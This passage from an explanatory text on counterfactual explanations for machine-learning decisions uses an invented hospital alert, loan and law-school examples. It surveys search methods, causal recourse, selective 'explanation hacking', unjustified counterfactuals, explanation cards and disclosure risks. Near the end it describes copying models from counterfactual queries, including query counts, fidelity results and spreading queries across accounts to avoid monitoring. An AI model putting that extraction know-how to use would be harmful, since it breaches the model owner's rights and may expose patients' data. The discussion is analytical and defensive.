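The total distance between the real record x and an altered record x′ is then

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where k runs over the inputs. On this scale the change in breathing is the smallest of the three in the table, so it would be the preferred explanation. The formula breaks down for an input that has the same value for more than half the patients, such as a rare diagnosis, because its MAD is zero. Many methods simply count any change in such an input as 1.

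The scale can change which features the search alters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their law school entrance exam score. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. Without scaling, the search mostly changed the grade average, because its range is much narrower than the exam score's. One student's average went from 3.7 to −1.6, and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. When they divided by the MAD, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed instead.

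The formula adds up plain differences rather than squared ones, which tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, so the change is easier to explain to someone. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones, so it spreads the change over every input. If the alert example used squared differences, the closest record with a score of 4.9 would have a respiratory rate of about 23, a lactate of about 2.7 and an age of about 61.

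The complete search problem is to find the x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered record and y′ is the target score, say 4.9. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and d penalizes moving away from the real patient's record. The weight λ sets how much the target matters relative to the distance. If λ is too small, the best solution is to change nothing and leave the alert on, so Wachter and colleagues raise λ until the output is close enough to the target.

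### Sets of inputs that change the decision

This formula treats the output as a number, whereas staff respond to whether the number reaches 5. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore define explanations in terms of the decision. They build on work from 2014 by David Martens and Foster Provost, who looked for words whose removal would change how a program classified a document. Most models cannot run with a vital sign missing, so instead of removing an input, one sets it to a replacement value chosen in advance, such as the average. An explanation is then a set of inputs E that meets two conditions:

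- Setting every input in E to its replacement value changes the decision.
- Doing so for only some of the inputs in E does not.

The second condition excludes unnecessary inputs. The replacement values for the alert could be a lactate of 1.0, a respiratory rate of 16 and an age of 60. Replacing either lactate or respiratory rate alone gives a score of 4.5, which cancels the alert, so each is an explanation by itself. Replacing age alone gives 5.3, so the alert remains. Replacing lactate and age together would cancel the alert, but the pair is not an explanation because replacing lactate alone is enough. If the hospital lowered its threshold to 4, replacing lactate or respiratory rate alone would no longer be enough, and the only explanation would be the two together.

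Age appears in none of these sets because its replacement value was 60, although an age of 40 would have cancelled the original alert. The choice of replacement values therefore needs a justification. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show how this choice changes the explanations, using a simulated lender that refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 23 per cent. For one rejected applicant, they first used the averages of all borrowers and found six explanations, including that the loan was $16,122 above average. Then they used the values they would expect from similar applicants whom the lender accepts. The loan was only $123 above the expected amount, and the sole explanation was an income $32,568 below expectation. They think the first version might suit an investor and the second the applicant.

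The approach works best for decisions that require some evidence, such as raising an alert. When a model raises no alert, the explanation is often just that there was not enough evidence. That is a weakness on a ward, where a missed alert can be a worse mistake than a false one. The 2017 definition is more helpful there, because a reviewer can ask what would have raised a score from 4.9 to 5.

### One alert explained in three ways

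An attribution explanation of the invented alert compares the patient with a baseline, here a patient with a lactate of 1.0, a respiratory rate of 16 and an age of 60, who scores 3.3. The patient with the alert scores 2.2 points more, of which lactate contributes 1.0, respiratory rate 1.0 and age 0.2. The doctor learns that lactate and respiratory rate raised the score equally and that age added little, but not how close the alert was to not happening. The contributions would be the same with a threshold of 4, even though two inputs would then have to change instead of one. They also depend on the baseline. If the baseline patient were 40, age would contribute 0.6.

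A rule-based explanation would be that a lactate of at least 3.0 and a respiratory rate of at least 26 are enough to trigger an alert in anyone aged 45 or over. Of the three explanations, only this one gives the doctor information about other patients. But the doctor could wrongly conclude from it that a lactate below 3.0 would have prevented the alert, when this 70-year-old would still have triggered it at 2.0.

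The counterfactual with a breathing rate of 20 shows exactly how much slower the patient would have had to breathe to avoid the alert, which neither of the others does. However, a doctor who is given only this counterfactual could easily think that lactate was irrelevant.

The explanations also rank the importance of the inputs differently. Age ranks a distant last by attribution but second by MAD distance, ahead of lactate. The rankings are consistent because the attribution compares the patient with a 60-year-old, while the distance measures how unusual a change would have to be to cancel the alert.

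Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, explain the difference using necessity and sufficiency. The fast breathing was necessary for the alert, in that the alert would not have occurred without it if everything else had stayed the same. It was not sufficient, because a patient with the same breathing and a normal lactate might not trigger an alert. Counterfactuals test whether a feature was necessary, while rules state which conditions are sufficient. In their analysis, attributions reflect sufficiency more than necessity.

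They also measured how much the kinds of explanation differ on real data. In a set of German credit applications with 20 inputs, they took the three inputs that the popular attribution methods LIME and SHAP ranked highest and tried to change the output by altering one of them at a time. The success rate was never above 50 per cent and was often below 30. Changing the remaining inputs together worked almost every time. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since a search has far more options with 17 inputs than with one, but it is a good reason not to assume that changing the most important input will change the output.

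The disagreement was larger for a model that predicts from 222 inputs whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient. The counterfactuals most often changed the measurements nurses take at triage. LIME gave the most weight to patients' complaints on arrival, and SHAP gave the most to demographic details. An auditor who used only LIME could have concluded that details such as race and insurance status hardly affected the model's predictions.

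### What makes a counterfactual good

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers that propose ways to compute counterfactuals. Six of the properties that researchers look for are especially relevant to scrutiny:

- Validity: the change really produces the other output. A respiratory rate of 21 fails this test, because the score is then exactly 5.
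- Closeness: the change is small on some chosen scale, such as MAD distance.
- Sparsity: the change involves few inputs.
- Plausibility: the altered record resembles that of a real person.
- Actionability: the person concerned could make the change.
- Diversity: when there are several explanations, they differ from one another.

No counterfactual is best on all of these. The closest one for the alert, in whole breaths and years, is a respiratory rate of 21 and an age of 69. It scores 4.98 and has a distance of 1.75, compared with 2 for a rate of 20 alone. But "if the patient had breathed 21 times a minute and been a year younger" is an odd thing to tell a doctor, and most people would accept the extra distance for a simpler statement.

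Making a counterfactual more plausible can make it less sparse and move it further from the original case. Suppose lactate and respiratory rate usually rise and fall together in the ward's records. A patient with a lactate of 3.0 and a rate of 20 would then be unusual, and a more typical patient without an alert might have a rate of 22 and a lactate of 2.5. That record has a score of 4.85, but it changes two inputs and has a distance of about 2.6. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, considers this conflict unavoidable, since a counterfactual cannot stay close to the original case and also be typical of cases with the other output.

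Wachter and colleagues deliberately ignored such connections between inputs, for two reasons. An accurate causal model is difficult to build. People can also use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data, and errors do not follow the connections. If a nurse miscounts a patient's breaths, the recorded respiratory rate changes but the lactate does not. So a record that would be odd for a real patient may be a realistic result of a recording error.

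The purposes differ most on whether a counterfactual must be actionable. Verma and colleagues write that a recommended counterfactual should never change something immutable, such as race. This is right for recourse, since nobody can become 40 again to avoid an alert. But the age counterfactual tells a reviewer that a 40-year-old with the same lactate and the same fast breathing would get no alert, and the reviewer can ask whether such patients are safe without one. In the pneumonia research of the 1990s, a counterfactual might have been that a patient would have counted as low risk with a history of asthma. A filter that allowed only actionable changes would have removed that counterfactual, and reviewers would have lost the clue it gave to the model's most dangerous rule.

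In the law school example, the MAD-scaled counterfactuals for both black students included a change of race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. None of the white students' counterfactuals included a change of race, although they were for the same network. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual without a protected attribute does not show that the attribute was irrelevant.

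Altmeyer adds faithfulness to the list, meaning that a counterfactual should be consistent with what the model has learned. He points out that researchers can generate plausible counterfactuals even for very fragile models, for example by using a second model that has learned what realistic data look like. A reader may then trust a bad model because the second model made its explanations look sensible. This is a serious problem for scrutiny, because if a model behaves strangely, a reviewer wants the counterfactuals to show it. However, a faithful but absurd suggestion is useless as advice to a claimant.

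Researchers mostly measure these properties by computer. None of the 39 papers in the 2020 review tested its counterfactuals on users, so a method's good score on closeness or sparsity does not show that people understand its explanations better.

### Gradient search

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals with the same mathematical tools that developers use to train neural networks. In training, a program adjusts the network's weights to fit the data. Here it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. The procedure has five steps:

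1. Start from an altered record with random values.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each input whether a slight increase would raise or lower the quantity to be minimised, and by how much.
3. Move every input a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeat until there is no further improvement.
4. If the output is still too far from the target, increase λ and continue.
5. Repeat the whole search from other random starts and keep the best result.

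For the alert, with a target score of 4.9, the best solution depends on λ. At λ = 1, it is the patient's real record, because any change would add more distance than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. At λ = 10, the best solution lowers the respiratory rate to about 21.7, which gives a score of 5.07 and does not cancel the alert. At λ = 100, it lowers the rate to about 20.2, which gives a score of 4.92 and cancels the alert. Only the respiratory rate changes, because changing it lowers the score most per unit of distance.

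The random starts are necessary because the search can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The search can also return impossible values for categorical variables. In the law school data, where race was coded as 0 or 1, the first searches returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed race at each of its two permitted values, ran the search separately for each and took the closer answer. This takes many runs when there are many categories.

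Gradients exist only for models whose output changes smoothly. The score from a model made of decision trees, such as eCARTv5, stays constant over a range of input values and then jumps, so the gradient usually gives no direction. Some methods for such models use the structure of the trees directly. Others need only the model's outputs. Genetic algorithms, for example, generate many altered records, keep the best, and combine or modify them over several rounds.

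With images, the same kind of search can change the label through alterations too faint for people to see, so explanations of medical images need further methods to produce recognisable changes.

### Integer programming for linear models

For a model that is a weighted sum, like the invented alert, a solver can find the best counterfactual with certainty. The developer lists the permitted values of each input, such as whole numbers for respiratory rate and steps of 0.1 for lactate. Every permitted value gets a variable that is 1 if the altered record uses it and 0 otherwise, and exactly one of these variables must be 1 for each input. The developer adds the condition that the score is below 5 and has the solver minimize the total distance. The solver can discard whole groups of combinations once it has shown that none can improve on the best solution found so far, so it does not have to try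 every one.

Further requirements can be added as conditions. With no restrictions, the solver would return a respiratory rate of 21 and an age of 69. If age must stay at 70, the best answer is a rate of 21 and a lactate of 2.9, with a distance of about 1.92. If only one input may change, the best answer is a rate of 20. If no permitted change works, the solver can prove that none does, which is important for recourse because the institution then knows that it has no useful advice to offer. Verma and colleagues report that such methods are fast and give guarantees, but only for models that are linear or consist of linear pieces.

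### Several different answers at once

A person who cannot follow one suggestion may be able to follow another, and a reviewer sees more of the model from several counterfactuals than from one. Random restarts sometimes provide several, but they can also return the same answer repeatedly. DiCE, whose name comes from "diverse counterfactual explanations", searches for a whole set together. Mothilal and colleagues give its objective, which is to minimise

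average miss + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity.

The "miss" is how far each counterfactual's output is from the desired output. The minus sign gives more varied sets of counterfactuals a better score. The method measures diversity with a determinant, a single number computed from a table of how similar each pair is. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s².

Let similarity be 1 ÷ (1 + distance). Two counterfactuals with respiratory rates of 20 and 19 are a third of a unit apart, so their similarity is 0.75 and their diversity is 0.44. A counterfactual that changes only the rate, to 20, and one that changes only the lactate, to 1.8, are five units apart, which gives a diversity of 0.97. The second pair is farther from the patient on average, but the doctor learns about two inputs from it instead of one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine which pair scores better.

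Asking for more counterfactuals makes the search harder. When Mothilal and colleagues asked for one counterfactual per patient from the hospital admission model, they always got a valid one. When they asked for eight, only 68 per cent were valid and distinct.

### Borrowing from real cases

Another way to avoid impossible records is to use existing ones. A method called FACE treats the cases in the training data as points on a map, connects them, and searches for the shortest route from the person's case to one with the desired output. Because every case on the route is real, the result is certainly possible, though it may be far from the person's own case if the data contain nobody similar.

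Borrowing is particularly attractive for records over time, such as a patient's last 24 hourly respiratory rates, because each reading is related to the ones around it. A search that treated the readings as independent might lower one from 26 to 8 and leave the hours on either side at 26. The result could be valid and sparse, but it would make no sense as a record of someone's breathing.

CoMTE, the method in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020), replaces entire series instead. Applied to a ward, it would take a patient whose record triggered no alert and copy that patient's whole respiratory rate curve into the record of the patient with the alert. If the alert remains, it might copy the heart rate curve as well. The aim is to find the donor and the set of curves that minimise

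(1 − f_c(x′))² + λ × (number of curves replaced),

where f_c(x′) is the probability that the model gives to the desired output, here "no alert". The explanation would be that the alert would have stayed off if the patient's breathing had followed the donor's course.

The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known procedure solves every case quickly. With 20 curves, there are more than a million possible selections for each donor. CoMTE therefore uses shortcuts that find acceptable answers in reasonable time but may miss the best one.

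Each borrowed curve comes from a real person, but the combination may be unrealistic. One patient's normal heart rate combined with another's collapsing blood pressure could be a record that no living patient would have. Replacing a whole day of readings is also an imprecise way to explain an alert that may depend on the last two hours. *M-CELS* (2024) addresses this second problem by first learning which stretches of each curve matter most to the prediction, then concentrating the replacement there. It also borrows from a similar case with a different output.

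Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *GenFacts*, argue that existing methods for time series still often produce invalid or implausible counterfactuals, and that researchers have put too much emphasis on sparsity. Their method trains a generator on the data to produce complete, realistic curves. It improved plausibility by 18.7 per cent over earlier methods, and participants in a human study found its counterfactuals the easiest to interpret. The tests used handwriting movements and radar recordings of hand gestures. Almost anyone can recognise a badly formed letter, but judging whether 24 hours of invented vital signs could belong to a real patient is much harder and requires a clinician.

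## Where counterfactual explanations mislead

A counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave its reader with a false belief. The invented alert from the previous section went off for a 70-year-old with a lactate of 3.0 and a respiratory rate of 26, and would have stayed off at a rate of 20. Suppose this patient has a serious infection and also needs an opioid for pain. Opioids slow breathing, so the rate drops to 20, the score drops from 5.5 to 4.9, and the alert stops, although the infection is as bad as before. Many patients on a ward receive opioids, and a doctor who remembers the explanation may find the slower breathing reassuring.

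The explanation was correct about the program, but it is a mistake to read it as a causal counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened to the patient if something in the world had been different.

### From the program to the patient

A causal question about the patient needs a second model, one that describes the patient's body. Here is a very simple one. Let U be the severity of the infection, which nobody can measure directly, and suppose that

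lactate = 1 + 0.5U,

respiratory rate = 16 + 2.5U.

The infection raises both measurements, and neither measurement affects the other. Real physiology is more complicated, but this is enough to show how the reasoning works. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a procedure with three steps for answering such questions:

1. Infer the hidden facts from what is known about this patient. A lactate of 3.0 implies U = 4, and so does a respiratory rate of 26.
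2. Make the change in question. If treatment halves the severity of the infection, U becomes 2.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. Lactate becomes 2.0, the rate becomes 21, and the score is 1.0 + 2.1 + 1.4 = 4.5, so there is no alert.

Both measurements give U = 4 only because the numbers are invented. With a real patient, the lactate might suggest a severity of 5 and the breathing a severity of 4. The causal model would then need an extra hidden term for each measurement, to represent whatever else affects it in this person.

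The opioid instead overrides the second equation and sets the rate to 20, leaving the severity U at 4 and the lactate at 3.0. For a recovering patient to breathe 20 times a minute, the severity would have to fall to 1.6, which would lower the lactate to 1.8 and the score to 4.3. The original counterfactual, with a rate of 20 and an unchanged lactate, therefore fits a sedated patient or a miscounted breathing rate, but not a recovering patient.

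The counterfactual is also a poor guide to when the alert would stop during recovery. This patient's score is 3.5 + 0.5U, where U is severity, so it falls below 5 once severity drops below 3. The alert would then stop while the patient is still breathing about 23 times a minute, because lactate has fallen too.

### Advice as an intervention

The same confusion affects advice to people who want a different decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual explanation gives people a target but not a way to reach it. In their example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her savings reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, so her total under this formula is $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000.

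But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so

savings = 0.3 × salary + a personal amount.

Pearl's first step gives a personal amount of $25,000 − $22,500 = $2,500. If her salary rises to $85,000, her savings rise to $28,000, and the total is exactly $225,000. A $10,000 raise is therefore enough, although the explanation gave the required raise as $25,000.

Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues describe a team choosing where to put a rice paddy to improve its harvest. A counterfactual might recommend a higher site, with everything else the same. But if the temperature drops by 1 °C for every 100 metres of elevation, the predicted harvest there may be no better. They prove that making only the changes named in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if none of the changed inputs affects any other input. They therefore want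 methods to account for the further effects of each action and search for the least demanding set of actions, rather than for the altered record closest to the original.

This would correct the advice about the loan and the rice, but not the advice about the opioid. Slowing the patient's breathing is easy, reliably changes the output, and has no effect on lactate or age, so it passes Karimi and colleagues' test.

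The opioid would improve the score without improving the condition that the score stands for. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) make this distinction in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. An action can lead to acceptance by the model without improving the person's real situation, and to recommend such an action is, in their words, "to recommend fooling the predictor". They require recommendations to improve the real situation, and they use causal knowledge to design decision systems that stay accurate after people have acted on the advice. The opioid would not affect an alert that used only lactate, for example, but that alert would ignore a vital sign that is informative for most other patients.

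*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) connects the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Most methods treat the model as fixed, but if enough borrowers follow advice that raises their scores and not their ability to repay, the scores stop predicting repayment. The paper proposes designing the model and the advice together, and reports that this reduces the incentive to game the model and improves its predictions.

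These proposals all depend on knowing the causes, and few institutions do. Verma and colleagues consider a complete causal model almost infeasible, since most datasets record only what happened and not what changed when somebody intervened. But they think partial causal knowledge is enough to make counterfactuals more useful. For example, a hospital that doesn't know everything that affects lactate can still use the fact that opioids slow breathing.

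Improvement is also the wrong aim for someone the model has misclassified. A benefit claimant wrongly flagged for fraud has no behaviour to improve and needs a way to contest the output.

*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reviews the counterfactual methods that work with any model. It concludes that these methods have no basis in causal theory and the major ones produce spurious correlations instead of causes and effects. This is a serious objection to using the methods for advice, but a much weaker one to using them for scrutiny. If a model relies on a spurious correlation, as the pneumonia models did with asthma, the reviewer needs a counterfactual that reveals it.

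### Choosing which counterfactual to show

Even a reader who understands this and treats the explanation only as a statement about the program sees just one or a few of the many counterfactuals.

Even the invented alert has a surprising number of counterfactual explanations. If age stays at 70, breaths are counted in whole numbers and lactate is measured in steps of 0.1, seven different changes would have just cancelled the alert, meaning that anything smaller would have left it on. One is six fewer breaths, another is a lactate 1.1 lower, and the other five combine smaller changes in both. If age can change as well, there are many more. All of these explanations are true, so somebody has to choose among them.

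The closest change under a distance formula depends on the data used to set the scale, even though the formula appears objective. On the scale used earlier, the closest change to a single input was a respiratory rate of 20, because the MAD for breathing was 3. On a ward where patients' breathing varied less and the MAD was 2, that change would have a distance of 3 instead of 2. For the same patient, model and alert, the closest change would then be an age of 44, at a distance of about 2.2. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe this problem in lending. One lender's data may equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two lenders may explain similar refusals differently. Neither scale measures how hard the change would be for the applicant.

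Barocas and colleagues think a better scale would measure how much money, time or effort a change would take. These amounts differ between people, and a lender could estimate them only by learning about applicants' health, families and plans. An institution that wanted to respect people's autonomy by giving them useful advice would therefore have to intrude on their privacy.

Another concern is the power that counterfactual explanations give to the decision-maker. A lender usually sets an interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend. When it tells a rejected applicant what would have got her a loan, it must choose which loan to describe, and it could choose the one that earns it the most. She may not realise that a different change would have got her a loan at a lower rate.

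Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, give an example in which the choice hides the main reason for a refusal. A bank's model rejects a 65-year-old. Two counterfactuals are true:

- He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger.
- He would have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year.

In their example, age had the most weight in the decision, and the first counterfactual is the closer one. But he cannot become younger, so a method meant to give useful advice will show him the second. He then starts paying off debts and never learns that he might have grounds to complain about age discrimination. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about race. An explanation limited to what people can change may persuade them that they controlled a decision that depended on something they could not change.

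Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a landlord whose building burned quickly because it violated fire regulations. He could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had put fountains along the walls instead of furniture. The statement gives them something they could do differently in their next apartment, and shifts responsibility from him to them.

They call the general problem explanation hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers analyze the same data in different ways until they get a publishable result. A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, and a company can search them for one that makes the model look reasonable, perhaps without intending to deceive. The vendor of the invented alert might always show counterfactuals about breathing, which sound medically sensible, and never show the one about age, which would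 raise doubts about how the model treats younger patients.

Attributions seem to carry this danger too, although Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think it is unique to counterfactuals. Whoever computes an attribution also chooses the baseline, and in the alert example a younger baseline patient tripled the contribution of age.

Their solution is to prefer explanations that give the core reasons for an output over those that give feasible advice. This is a good principle for anyone who wants to contest a decision, but they offer no method for finding the core reasons. Attribution and MAD distance ranked the inputs of the invented alert differently, so there may be no single fact about which input mattered most.

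Institutions can still make the choice of counterfactuals less arbitrary. Researchers limit p-hacking by publishing their analysis plan before they see the data, and an institution could likewise fix its selection rule before it makes any decisions. Barocas and colleagues ask that institutions at least disclose their method. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to choose explanations in the interest of the person who receives them, like a lawyer's duty to a client. The simplest way to help reviewers is to show them the counterfactuals that involve age or race next to the ones that people can act on.

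### Counterfactuals without data behind them

Models return an output for any input, including combinations that never occurred in their training data. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh mention a counterfactual in which a patient gains weight and lowers their body mass index. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, so an adult cannot do both. The model will still calculate a score for that record, and it may be the desired one.

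Suppose the hospital replaces the alert formula with a random forest of decision trees. By chance, the forest has learned to raise no alert for patients of about 70 who have a lactate near 3.0 and breathe exactly 25 times a minute, although it raises one if they breathe 24 or 26 times. The closest counterfactual for the patient is then a rate of 25. The model treats almost every similar patient as high-risk, and the search has found a small exception. But the doctor who sees this counterfactual will naturally conclude that the case was borderline and that one miscounted breath could have caused the alert.

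*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) defines a condition that rules out such gaps. A counterfactual is justified if a path connects it to a real training case that the model classified correctly, and the output never changes along that path. The record with a rate of 25 does not meet this condition, because every path out of the gap passes through records with an alert.

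To test for the problem, they take a case and find the closest training case to which the model correctly gave the other output. They randomly generate many artificial cases within that distance of the original case and run them through the model. They then check which artificial cases with the other output connect to a real case through a chain of close neighbours that share that output. They demonstrated the test on artificial data in two interlocking crescents, using a deliberately simple forest of three decision trees. The forest was right on 98 per cent of the cases left out of its training, but near one case the test found a pocket containing no training case with the pocket's output, which shows that a very accurate model can still have misleading counterfactuals.

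Laugel and colleagues report that the risk of unjustified counterfactuals is high on several other datasets, and that most leading methods do not distinguish them from justified ones. Methods that treat the model as a black box often cannot make this distinction because they lack access to the training data.

They warn that an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases is useless to a physician and possibly dangerous. This is right if the physician uses it to judge how close the patient was to the threshold. But a developer would want to know about the gap in the model's alerts, because a real patient who breathes 25 times a minute could get no alert. Filtering out unjustified counterfactuals would make the explanations more sensible but would not close the gap. It would be better to withhold such counterfactuals from physicians and send them to the people who maintain the model.

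### Further changes and new versions

Some counterfactuals are well supported by data but still fail when another input changes slightly. At a rate of 20, the hypothetical alert does not fire with a lactate of 3.0 but fires with a lactate of 3.2, a difference of only half the median absolute deviation (MAD) for lactate.

People who act on advice always change in ways the advice doesn't mention, if only by getting older. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment. The lender refuses an applicant and tells her to increase her income, without mentioning that her length of employment also matters. She takes a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, and the lender refuses her again. Verma and colleagues conclude that explanations should also state what must not change.

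Going further in the recommended direction can also be a mistake. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their current job over people with five or more. An applicant who knows only that longer employment would have helped might wait too long to reapply. Someone who can complete only part of a recommended change may end up worse off than before.

The model may change before the person returns. Suppose the hospital retrains the alert and the weight on lactate rises from 0.5 to 0.6. At a rate of 20, the patient would now score 5.2 and trigger an alert, and only a rate of 17 or less would prevent it. Lenders routinely retrain their models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change, and the lenders' own explanations may change how borrowers behave.

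Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who does what it recommends gets the loan even if the model has since changed. This would protect people who spend a year following the advice. It would also force lenders to make loans they have since found to be bad risks, so they would probably want the promise to expire.

Retraining matters less for scrutiny, because a counterfactual about last night's alert is still true of the model version that produced it. The hospital only has to keep that version so that a reviewer can run it again.

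### Explanation Cards

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that whoever provides a counterfactual should also state how far it can be trusted. They begin with what readers take for granted. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account learns that she would get a loan with $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save all of it, and apply again at 34. Her plan relies on two properties of the model:

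- Monotonicity: having more than $14,000, or a higher income, will not hurt her.
- Stability of the counterfactual: the advice will still hold when other facts have changed a little, such as her age.

Günther and colleagues think an applicant who receives a counterfactual explanation may assume that the change it describes would also work for other applicants with a similar background.

These assumptions are reasonable for a weighted sum, in which each input always moves the score in the same direction. In a random forest, each tree divides people at particular values, such as 39.5 hours of work a week, and the forest combines the outputs of all its trees. The region of favourable outputs can therefore have a jagged edge and isolated patches. Günther and colleagues trained a forest of 20 trees on census data from California to predict whether people have a high income. For one person they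 plotted, the counterfactual failed if the person worked more hours than it suggested, and it was not stable in either sense.

They also prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative, meaning it does not narrow down how the model treats other cases. The counterfactual fixes the output for one exact record. If the model could be any continuous function, it could return that output there and still return anything for the next hundred applicants. Monotonicity alone does not help, because it only covers records on a line that starts at the counterfactual, and the chance that a real applicant lies exactly on that line is zero. A counterfactual with a region of stability around it is informative, because real applicants can fall within that region.

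This is a low standard, since the region may be tiny. The card therefore has to state its size. One example uses German credit data, in which the amounts are still in Deutschmarks. The card tells an applicant without savings that she would get the loan if she opened a savings account and put 100 DM into it. It adds that:

- the advice holds for any larger amount of savings, as long as she does not open a checking account;
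- her housing and other credits make no difference;
- changes in her job or in the number of people who depend on her may alter the decision;
- similar applicants under 26.5 years of age get the same refusal and the same advice.

A card can also reveal strange behaviour in a model. In another example, someone with a bachelor's degree would get a favourable income prediction if they had a master's degree and worked 32 hours a week. The card guarantees this only as long as the person's education "does not exceed a master's degree". A reader of the original counterfactual would hardly have suspected that a doctorate might undo the favourable prediction.

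For the invented alert, a card could show that the alert would also have stayed off at any breathing rate below 20 if the lactate was at most 3.1 and the patient was at most 72 years old. It could add that six fewer breaths would have cancelled the alert for any patient with a rate of 25 or 26, a lactate between 2.8 and 3.1 and an age between 66 and 71. The doctor would learn how little the lactate could rise before these statements stopped applying, which the counterfactual alone does not show.

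The words "any rate below 20" should worry the doctor. A patient who breathes four times a minute after an opioid overdose is close to death. If that patient were 70 and had a lactate of 3.0, the model would give a score of 3.3, the same as for the healthy baseline patient in the previous section. Monotonicity helps a borrower, who can't have too much money, but many vital signs are dangerous both when they are too high and when they are too low, so a monotone model is wrong about them. The card would not include a warning about this, but a doctor could notice the problem from the information on it.

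Cards therefore solve much of the problem of instability, at least for some models. Günther and colleagues computed the regions for counterfactuals only with single decision trees, whose branches show the limits directly. They did not do so for the random forest they used to illustrate the problem. For a forest or a neural network, a provider would need another way to establish that the output stays the same throughout a region. Testing many random points would help but could miss a small area where the output changes.

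The other problems remain. The provider chooses which counterfactual goes on the card. The card describes the current version of the model, so it no longer applies after retraining. The card for the credit model includes a warning that acting on the advice may change other inputs, but it doesn't show whether someone with 100 DM in savings is really more likely to repay. A card for the alert could be accurate and still leave out that an opioid would stop the alert.

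It is also unclear whether people would read the cards correctly. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, though they cite an experiment in which lay people found counterfactuals that cover a region easier to understand than single ones. A doctor on a night shift probably doesn't have time to study four paragraphs, unlike a loan applicant with months to plan, so in a hospital the cards would be more useful to the people who approve and audit the model.

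A card also relies on the honesty of its provider, because a developer can build a model that makes unfair decisions but produces counterfactuals that look fair. Someone outside the company therefore needs access to the model itself.

### Disclosure and copying

Most of these remedies require institutions to reveal more, whether through several counterfactuals, larger regions or a tool that lets people try out changes. Barocas and colleagues point out that this can eventually reveal the whole model, which companies want to avoid.

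A few counterfactuals can be enough to reconstruct a simple model. Suppose an outsider knows that the alert depends on a weighted sum of three inputs, and asks what exact value of each input, changed alone, would bring one patient's score to the threshold. The answers are a rate of 21, a lactate of 2.0 and an age of 45. So 5 breaths, 1 unit of lactate and 25 years all have the same effect on the score. The outsider can then work out the relative weights and predict every alert the model will raise.

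Copying a complex model takes more questions, but not an impractical number. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, copied neural networks that predicted income, criminal reoffending and credit card default. They asked each network for an output and a counterfactual for each case, then trained a new network on both. Each question gave them two training examples, one on each side of the boundary between the outputs. They measured success by fidelity, the share of new cases on which the copy and the original agree.

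With 250 questions, fidelity was about 90 per cent or higher for all three networks. With 1,000 questions, it was about 94 per cent for income, 93 for reoffending and 98 for credit card default. An attack on the income model without counterfactuals reached only 81 per cent after more than 8,000 questions. The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the advantage of counterfactuals, because poor training of the copy partly explains the weaker results without them. On the reoffending data, the attack without counterfactuals improved from 71 to 85 per cent when the attacker could try several network designs.

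The attackers gained little from knowing the design of the original network and more from knowing what realistic cases look like. When they had to invent cases at random, fidelity on the income data fell to about 85 per cent. Copying was easier when the system returned several counterfactuals per question, so the variety that helps a claimant or a reviewer also helps an attacker. Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that monitoring would stop such attacks, because an attacker can send all the questions at once, divide them among several accounts, and make them look like ordinary use.

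These results do not justify a general refusal to explain decisions, though institutions may cite them for that purpose. The attack requires a system that answers hundreds of questions about cases the attacker chooses. A claimant can't copy a neural network from one letter about her own case. An institution could answer questions only about real cases and still explain every decision it makes. If claimants pooled their letters, or an advocacy group collected enough of them, they might reconstruct a good part of the model. That would hardly harm a public agency, since the people it decides about have a strong claim to know its rules.

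There are two better reasons to limit public access to a model. If people can easily fake the inputs, as in some fraud detection, they could use a copy of the model to test in advance which false claims will pass. Verma and colleagues also warn that someone with many answers from a model may be able to infer information about the data behind it, which in a hospital means patients' records. In both cases, an institution can still give full access to an independent auditor under a duty of confidentiality, who can then search for the counterfactuals that the institution chose not to show.

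## Checking a medical diagnosis with counterfactuals
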